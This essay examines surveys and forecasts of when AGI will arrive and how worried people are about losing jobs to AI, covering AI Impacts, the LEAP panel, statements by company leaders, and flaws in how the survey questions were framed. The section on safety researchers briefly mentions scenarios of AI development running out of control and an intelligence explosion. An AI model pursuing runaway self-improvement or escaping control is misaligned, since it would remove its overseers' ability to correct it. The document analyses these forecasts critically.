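
Some more recent polls divide workers by rank or pay. In the CNBC and SurveyMonkey survey, more than half of workers and two-thirds of students said entry-level workers were the most at risk of losing opportunities because of AI. In a 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist, people thought low-paid workers were at risk and that high earners and technology companies would gain, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. Entry-level workers include trainee accountants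 and new warehouse pickers, and low-paid workers include many call-centre staff and cleaners, so both groups cover desk and manual work.

In the older AP-NORC survey, people without a college degree were twice as likely as graduates to think it very likely that someone in their household would lose a job to automation. Three-quarters of respondents thought there was at least some chance that machines would replace many retail workers. Concern has since spread to people preparing for graduate jobs. Four in ten students in the CNBC and SurveyMonkey survey said they had considered changing their field of study because of AI, and a quarter of workers had considered changing industries.

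### Whether an earlier date makes people more worried

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who had also worked on the 2018 survey of American AGI forecasts, ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults to test whether people's fears about work depend on when they expect advanced AI. If they do, telling people it is coming soon should make them more afraid. UC Merced published the paper's abstract in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) and a longer account in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

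Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" would be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth, a control group, got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their opinion of several policies.

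Earlier dates generally made no difference to how worried people were about job losses, and didn't increase support for retraining workers, limiting automation or universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read predictions that AI would replace workers, they found them somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

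The university's article is less consistent than the abstract. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. That's plausible, since in March 2024 a prediction for 2026 meant machines would be ready to replace nurses within about two years. The 2060 result could also be a fluke, because a study that compares several groups on several questions will sometimes produce a significant result by chance.

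The experiment is weaker evidence about people who actually expect advanced AI soon. According to the university's article, reading the predictions hardly changed participants' estimates of when job losses would happen. Someone who reads "2026" and doesn't believe it has no reason to change their worries or their politics. To test the effects of a real change in expectations, researchers would need a more convincing message, or would have to follow the same people over several years as their expectations changed. The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference of five percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

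The experiment also did not test the common view's order of events, in which job losses come before AGI. The text presented job losses as a result of transformative AI, so it gave both the same date. A participant who expected ordinary software to take over office work long before then had no reason to worry more or less after reading it.

Telling people how large the risk is may affect them more than giving them a date. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search company Indeed, showed workers in the United States and Japan data suggesting that generative AI might replace more jobs than they had thought. American workers, especially those with more education, became more pessimistic about future demand for labour, but no more interested in learning to use the technology. Japanese workers became more willing to use it at work.

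## When researchers and forecasters expect AGI

Between 2016 and 2024, AI researchers brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 19 years. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times, and the year by which their combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing has become earlier with each new survey.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
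| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The first three dates are from Grace and colleagues. The results of the fourth survey came out in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio (2026) reports the new date. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. HLMI is also harder to build than AGI in the usual sense. (Researchers who forecast the automation of every occupation, instead of every task, gave a date of 2098.)

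Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the date moved by thirteen years. It had moved by one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out during the period of rapid change. Researchers probably did change their minds, even though Grace and colleagues also changed whom they invited, from authors at two conferences to authors at six venues. Authors from the four added venues had similar opinions to authors from the original two, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain the shift.

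Their forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved, though. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates couldn't move thirteen years closer. But that doesn't explain why 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys. Researchers in 2023 expected machines to do everything 14 years sooner than researchers in 2016 had, but expected most of those individual tasks later. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their judgement of what machines still couldn't do.

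Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years from 2023, fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly. However, 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, which suggests that 19 years is too long. On the other hand, 19 years may be too short because HLMI requires human-level performance in even the slowest area, and the median doesn't reflect how long that would take.

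The 2024 survey left out engineers who build commercial systems without publishing, and it probably included too few staff from the leading AI companies. Those staff may expect HLMI sooner than academics do, in which case the survey's date is too late for the field as a whole. But Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the date too early.

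In each of the first three surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A survey that reached more graduates of Asian universities would therefore produce an earlier date for that reason alone. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

The newest answers are almost two years old, so the respondents hadn't seen any of the systems that companies released in 2025 and 2026. Nobody has published a newer round. The date has moved earlier in every survey, so the same researchers might now name a year in the 2030s.

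### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent answers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it also surveys members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an AI system that people can buy and that meets two conditions:

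- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (one who is better than nine in ten colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

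It's easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance. It is only their 50% year if AGI arrives this century, and they gave a 20% chance that it won't. To get the overall chance for a year $t$, one has to multiply:

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% for 2039 and 60% for 2065, so the overall 50% year is between 2050 and 2065, perhaps in the late 2050s. This is rough, because the expert who gave the middle answer to one question may not have given the middle answer to the other. The forecast is also about what the panel will agree on, which differs slightly from whether AGI exists. The institute blurred this difference in an earlier report and then corrected it.

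LEAP's date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, which is odd because LEAP's version of AGI looks easier to build. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it can cost several times a human wage. The LEAP panel also answered 16 months later, after seeing much better systems.

Several differences could explain the gap between 2042 and 2050. LEAP's system has to be on sale and convince most of a panel, while HLMI only has to be feasible. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold science back, so they could ignore wars and economic crises. It also averages everyone's probability curves, whereas LEAP reports the median answer. The economists and policy researchers on the LEAP panel may also expect slower progress than people who write machine-learning papers. No one has tested how much each difference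 matters, so the gap doesn't show that the two groups disagree about the technology.

### The public and the experts on the same questions

LEAP is one of the few surveys to give the public and experts identical questions. For this wave, it published the public's forecasts for software tasks, but not a date for AGI. The software forecasts use measurements by METR, a non-profit research group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, known as their time horizon. On 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast how long it would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours, about a full working day.

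The table's last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the date when the horizon would reach eight hours if it kept growing at the pace each group expected for the rest of 2026.

| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median 50% year for eight hours | Eight hours if the 2026 pace continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | December 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | September 2027 |
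| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | September 2027 |

In the public's answers, growth from 1.5 hours to 3 hours between 20 April and the end of December is one doubling in just over eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 more doublings, or roughly another year at the same rate. The public's median answer was 2037, about ten years later than that rate implies.

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but disagreed about everything after it. The superforecasters' two answers are consistent with each other. The experts' answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026, and the public's only if it almost stops. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power or good training data. But many people in all three groups probably answered the two questions separately, without working out how fast the horizon would have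 to grow, and people often underestimate growth by doubling.

The 2026 forecasts also went out of date quickly. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already longer than the public expected by the end of the year and close to what the experts and superforecasters expected. This is some evidence for earlier dates, but METR's benchmark contains software tasks, and a system could get much better at programming without getting much better at tasks such as negotiating a contract.

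The public also expects slower progress than the experts do on subjects other than software. According to Portfolio, the public expected less in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public's was 10%. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which Americans expected AGI within ten years, unless the more concrete questions made people more cautious.

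The panel has also slightly raised its estimate of AI's overall importance. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9, and the rise of human beings of level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but barely changed for the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

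Although their average was near 8, experts thought AI could have a more extreme effect than electricity. In spring 2026 they gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10, so they thought there was about one chance in three that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the invention of farming.

### Company leaders and AI safety researchers

People who run AI companies, and some of the researchers who worry most about AI, expect much faster progress than the respondents to either survey. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies. The table lists some of their statements. Amodei's is from a 2025 news report by AFP journalist Tom Barfield, and Clark's is from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Altman's and Musk's are from Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*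 (2026), and Kokotajlo's is from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

| Who | Position | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | By early 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor without help |
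| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| Elon Musk | Head of a rival AI company | Around the end of July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Autumn 2026 | An "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 |

These statements are about different events, and only Amodei's is explicitly about AGI. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. "Singularity" is a vaguer word for a time when technology changes too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. Altman and Musk gave no test for it, so it's unclear what would show they were wrong.

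Amodei's statement is also very hard to prove wrong. "As early as 2026" is the earliest date he thought possible, and someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2026 could say the same. The year is almost over, and if AGI doesn't arrive in the next few weeks, that will be weak evidence about his judgement. Clark's forecast is much more useful because it has a probability, a deadline and a fairly clear event. But it isn't a forecast of AGI, since a system that could build its own successor might be poor at other work, though perhaps not for long.

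Company leaders have a financial reason to say AGI is close. Their companies need investors to pay for very expensive computing, and investors will pay more if they think the product is about to change the world. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thought even the leaders' warnings about danger were partly a way to present themselves as the only people fit to control the technology.

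This is a good reason not to take their word for it, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. They also see models months before anyone else. Some people in the industry are acting on similar beliefs. Axios reported in August 2026 that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several other researchers to found Discovery Loop, a start-up intended to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research. A famous researcher can raise money for such a company whether or not the idea works, so his move only shows that he thinks it's worth trying.

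Kokotajlo has a different interest. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development runs out of control, so an intelligence explosion in 2027 would make him look right. He doesn't seem to want one, and said he was "scared, sad, and angry". He said it would happen in 2027 "after all", which suggests he had expected a later date for a while.

Other people in AI safety made similar statements around the same time. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill a very large number of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, meaning that she was extending a trend without correcting for reasons it might not hold. Mother Jones describes this as a small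 community, in which Christiano and Cotra are married to each other, so three alarmed people aren't three independent pieces of evidence. Most people in the community think the most extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

The main new evidence behind these statements is a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development at the company was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models was the main cause. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

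Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version. McCandlish said the data could have helped competitors. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much", and Cotra herself called for far more concrete evidence. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work, so some critics think it is a weak check on the company.

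Even if METR is right, doubling the pace doesn't lead to AGI by 2027 unless AGI was already very near. Suppose AGI was 16 years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would take eight years and arrive in 2034. For AGI to arrive by 2027, the pace would have to keep increasing, with each better model making the next one arrive even sooner. Kokotajlo thinks this will happen. People who expect later dates tend to think something else will become the bottleneck, such as chip supply or the time needed to run large experiments.

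Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison of research decisions by Anthropic's models and by human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but the paper warns that this is probably too high. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and employees of the company that makes the tool may be especially likely to overestimate it.

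Forecasters outside the companies were much less confident about a large acceleration when METR asked them in August 2025. They gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Their estimates are far below Clark's 60%, although his was for a different event and they answered before the 2026 models existed.

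The typical AI researcher takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously but doesn't expect a sudden one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent thought the argument for it had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. For Kokotajlo's forecast to be right, AI would have to become good enough to do AI research very soon and then improve this much within months instead of decades, and most of these researchers thought both were unlikely.

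### Whether AGI has already arrived

Of the researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore a little over two years away, or around 2029, more than twenty years before LEAP's 2050.

The definition probably explains a lot of that gap. As Playtech reports it, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it originally learned. "A wide range" could mean half of all desk work, whereas LEAP's definition requires 90% of the tasks in every desk job. Cybernews's definition also had no cost condition, and a well-trained person is easier to match than someone who is better than nine in ten professionals. The small sample, or the models released between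 May and October, may explain the rest.

Respondents distinguished AGI from superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence exists. But 26.2% said that AI can already improve itself by helping to build better versions with little human involvement. That is slightly more than the share who said AGI exists, so a few of them must think that a system can improve itself this way without being generally intelligent.

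OpenAI encouraged the argument with its "AGI era" announcement for GPT-6 Astra, but the phrase doesn't necessarily mean that AGI already exists. OpenAI also describes AGI loosely, without specifying how many problems a system must solve or how reliably.

There is a reasonable case that the claim is true. The leading systems can each draft a contract, audit a set of accounts, write a program and explain a proof, and no human is good at all of these. Someone who saw one system do all this from typed instructions in 2015 would probably have called it AGI, and it seems a bit unfair to make the test harder each time a machine passes it. Musk argues similarly that AI is "already superhuman at many things".

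Musk's version is weaker, because a system can be superhuman at many things without being general, just as a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. A general system would have to be able to do ordinary intellectual tasks, and there are still plenty that today's systems can't do. In OpenAI's test with the Medicaid question, even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra often failed to get the same question right five times out of five. An accountant who did the same calculation five times might also get it wrong once. But a competent accountant usually knows which answers to double-check, and an employer can learn what kinds of mistakes to expect from them.

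METR's findings at Anthropic are also evidence against the claim, if AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work. AI research is intellectual work. If a company had AI that could do all of it, the company could run thousands of copies day and night, and research would probably go much more than twice as fast. This argument isn't conclusive, since the copies would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. But Anthropic still employs human researchers, presumably because they can do things its models can't.

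LEAP's panel clearly didn't think that AGI, as LEAP defines it, existed in spring 2026, since its median forecast was 2050. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses an even stricter definition, under which AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Most people wouldn't count as generally intelligent on their own by that standard, which might be a reason to think it is too high.

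For someone who wants to know whether their job is safe, the name "AGI" matters less than whether a system can do the whole job for weeks without anyone checking its work. A company could call its model AGI and still need a person to check what it does.

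## How much the survey dates can be trusted

Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, answered in December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. These dates are 56 years apart, although the two events sound almost the same.

The gap isn't new. The table adds the dates that Grace and colleagues give for the first three surveys.

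| Survey | 50% year for every task (HLMI) | 50% year for every occupation (full automation of labour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for tasks and occupations don't always move together. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Someone who followed only the date for occupations would have concluded in 2022 that researchers were losing confidence in AI.

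The survey gives one date for AI beating humans at all tasks and a later one for AI automating all occupations, so anyone citing it can choose between them. After the 2023 round, VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* accurately reported 2047, while *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs* (Catacora, 2024) gave 2116 in its headline, which was also accurate. Academics seem to prefer the earlier date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations.

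### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways, and each respondent sees only one. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, the respondent gets a probability, such as 50%, and says how many years it will take to reach it. In the "fixed-years" version, the respondent gets a number of years, such as 20, and says how likely the event is to happen by then.

People with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both versions of the question. If they thought machines had a 50% chance of replacing shop assistants by 2043, they would answer "50%" when given the year and "2043" when given the probability. The researchers' answers in 2023 didn't match. Among those given the year 2043, the median probability was 50%, according to Adamczewski's analysis. But among those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year.

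Respondents who named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combines the two groups to get the widely quoted date of 2047. Using only one version of the question would have given a date of about 2040 or about 2057.

Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the difference almost certainly comes from the question, not the people answering it. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016 and 2022. The reason is less clear, but people asked when the chance will reach 10% may feel they should name a fairly near year, and then put the 50% year not too long after it. People given a list of years can write a low probability next to each.

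The scale can have a much larger effect than this when people find the event hard to imagine. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mentions a study in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's researchers replied that this problem is specific to measuring very small probabilities. That is probably right, and the dates for AGI don't involve probabilities that small. But the study makes one reassuring point in AI Impacts' *FAQ* less convincing, which is that four different questions about outcomes like extinction got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. If all four asked for percentages,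 respondents may just have been choosing the same small round numbers each time.

The change in HLMI dates between surveys is more reliable than any single date, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question every time. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that researchers gave in 2022 with the versions combined. So researchers did start to expect HLMI sooner, even if the 2047 date is unreliable.

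### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

Two possible explanations for the gap between tasks and occupations fail when checked against the data: the year-or-probability effect and the curves that AI Impacts fits to people's answers. Adamczewski published the median answers from 2023 without any curve-fitting.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
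| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in both versions of the question and in the raw answers. The fitted curves can distort individual answers, and one turned a respondent's 90% chance after 150 years into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through everyone's answers, the combined results hardly changed.

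Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They mention two differences between the questions that might contribute, but nobody seems to have tested either. According to Portfolio, the cause was still unclear after the 2024 survey.

First, only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that no major disruption would hold science back. Someone who expects a world war or a long depression could therefore give a later date for occupations. This probably explains a few years of the gap, but it could explain all 69 years only if respondents were extremely pessimistic about the century.

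The other difference, which seems a more promising explanation, is what came before the question. Before answering about all occupations, people had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to go and give a date for that. They therefore had a hard case in mind, perhaps a judge or a nursery teacher, and full automation can't come before the last job is automated. People who answered about "every task" got no such prompt, and many of them may have pictured a very clever computer without going through the tasks one by one. AI Impacts could test this quite easily by giving half the respondents the question about occupations without the earlier questions.

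If this is the explanation, it isn't obvious which date is better. Thinking about hard cases usually makes a forecast more careful, but it can also make people too pessimistic, because they can think of a job that today's machines are bad at more easily than they can imagine the machine that will do it.

People may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's researchers, replying to criticism of its survey, called the idea that an occupation is equivalent to its tasks "reasonably disputed". A hospital pharmacist checks doses, answers nurses' questions and orders stock. A machine might do all those tasks and still be a bad pharmacist, because a pharmacist also notices when a prescription looks odd and decides whom to ring about it. But noticing an odd prescription is a task too, so AI Impacts' definition, read literally, covers it. This explanation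 therefore holds only if respondents had a narrower idea of a task than the one they were given.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects that respondents weren't thinking very hard. He asks whether they really expect machines to do everything better than people and then sit unused for several generations. Probably few of them do, because different people answered the two questions and nobody had to reconcile the dates. But the criticism is partly fair, because a researcher with a well-worked-out view of the future should give about the same answer to either question, and the two groups' answers were far apart.

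Another weakness of the date for occupations is that it reflects almost nobody's opinion. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave chances near zero for 2080 and 2100, and another gave chances near 100%. Averaging the two groups gives around 50%, so the 50% year falls in a period when few respondents thought the chance was near 50%. The answers about tasks were less polarised.

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as one and giving both equal weight. He also takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This would stop people from picking whichever date suits them. However, the combined date includes part of any error in the dates for occupations or tasks. If the warm-up questions push the occupation dates too far into the future, for example, some of that error remains.

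He recommends giving the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than 2073 alone, and showing how much respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

The raw answers about occupations have shifted somewhat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey expected to wait 100 years for an even chance of full automation. In 2023 the median was 70 years.

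### Dates that leave some people out

A median date can also depend on whose answers are counted. In the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents answered that machines will never be able to do every type of job. With all respondents included, the median answer is therefore "never" rather than a year.

The median of 11 to 15 years counts only the 28.3% of respondents who expect AGI. Half of that group is 14.15% of all respondents, which falls between the 13.1% who expect AGI within ten years and the 19.8% who expect it within fifteen. A newspaper could therefore report that most Swedes don't expect AGI, or that Swedes who expect AGI think it will come in the late 2030s, but the second report would be badly wrong without the words "who expect AGI".

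The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 leaves something out in a similar way. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts on its LEAP panel thought 80% likely. Their overall chances are 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% at

$$2050 + \frac{50-40}{60-40}\times 15 = 2057.5$$

So the experts' overall 50% year is about 2057, seven years later than the date that people usually quote.

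This calculation can give the wrong date because it treats a group's medians as if they were one person's forecast. Suppose there are three experts. Ann is certain that AGI will arrive this century and gives a 50% chance that, if it does, it will come by 2050. Ben's two probabilities are 80% and 80%, and Carl's are 40% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 50%, 64% and 8%, and the median of those is 50%. The date by which this group's median expert gives AGI a 50% chance is therefore 2050, and the calculation would put it several years too late. With other answers it could be too early, and finding the right date would require the individual forecasts.

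### Questions that people misunderstand

The AIMS survey's two-year median for AGI is nearly useless as a forecast. The survey didn't define AGI, so it's impossible to know what event respondents were predicting.

Defining the event doesn't help if people agree with whatever statement they are shown. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll where 64% of Americans thought it likely that AI will do any intellectual task a human can, 61% also thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. At least a quarter must have said both. The two statements could both be true if AI matched people and then stopped improving, but computers already calculate and search far faster than people do, so a machine that could also do everything else would be ahead of us overall. More likely, many respondents had no firm opinion and found each statement reasonable when they read it. Either percentage would seem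 convincing if reported alone, but the two suggest roughly opposite conclusions.

Experts and the people who write survey questions can also misunderstand them. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outperforms any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and writes novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. According to the report, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

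The panellists predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred. They were forecasting vote shares, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw* compares this with an American presidential election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning, and his chance could easily be 90%.

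In December 2025 the blogger titotal, who credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake first, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't happen, she expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP scores the answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the outcomes they expect, so her best answer is

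$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

Conversely, if she had the same opinion of her colleagues and answered 23%, she would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point. By 2 December 2025 it had changed the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It made the same change to its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

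It also defended asking about the panel's votes, which anyone can count. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so nobody could mark a direct forecast right or wrong. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that if someone is going to call progress rapid whatever happens, it's more useful to know what they think everyone else will say. The question was one of 18, and in Karger's view it had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

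titotal agreed that the rest of the report might be fine, but thinks the answers to this question are beyond repair. Most panellists probably didn't do the arithmetic above. Some just gave the chance of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to having misread the question. The correction made the report describe the question accurately, but it couldn't show which question people had answered.

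*A major flaw* also criticises the slowest of the three scenarios, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" and accept a description of substantial progress. Seeing that as the bottom of the scale may have nudged everyone's expectations upwards. A researcher at the institute replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened by 2025. We can't know how much difference this made without a second version of the question that has a slower scenario at the bottom.

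For LEAP's AGI date, the experts gave an actual probability that most of the panel would agree AGI exists, so the date avoids the voting problem. It still depends partly on what each expert expects the other panelists to think. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks her colleagues will take five more years to agree it exists, should answer 2050.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Even with better survey questions, we wouldn't know whether anyone can forecast AGI. Some forecasts are now old enough to check. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This is very close to what AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Simon was wrong by at least 41 years.

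His colleagues were more cautious than this example suggests. In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll that asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The people who said 20 years were wrong, while those who said more than 50 could still be right. Those who said 50 were predicting roughly 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, though ChatGPT fell well short of an adult in most respects.

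Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study. Over a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people always say "about twenty years", the predicted date moves back a year every year. People may favor twenty years because it is soon enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will check. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed.

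Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that expert surveys "don't have a good track record". Torres cited 2012 research in which experts were no more accurate than the public. If that was Armstrong and Sotala's study, "no more accurate" is a bit strong, because many of the dates in their collection hadn't arrived by 2012 and couldn't yet be checked. The collection also came mostly from people who had chosen to make a public prediction, and someone who thinks AGI is 150 years away has little reason to announce it.

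The AI Impacts dates haven't receded in this way. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years. If respondents were repeating "twenty years" out of habit, the wait would have stayed about the same. But the latest wait, 18 years, is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala warned about. If it stays there in the next few surveys, that would suggest the dates have started to recede.

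The public's short forecasts have done badly so far. The two years that AIMS respondents forecast ended in 2025, although those who thought AGI already existed would presumably say they were right.

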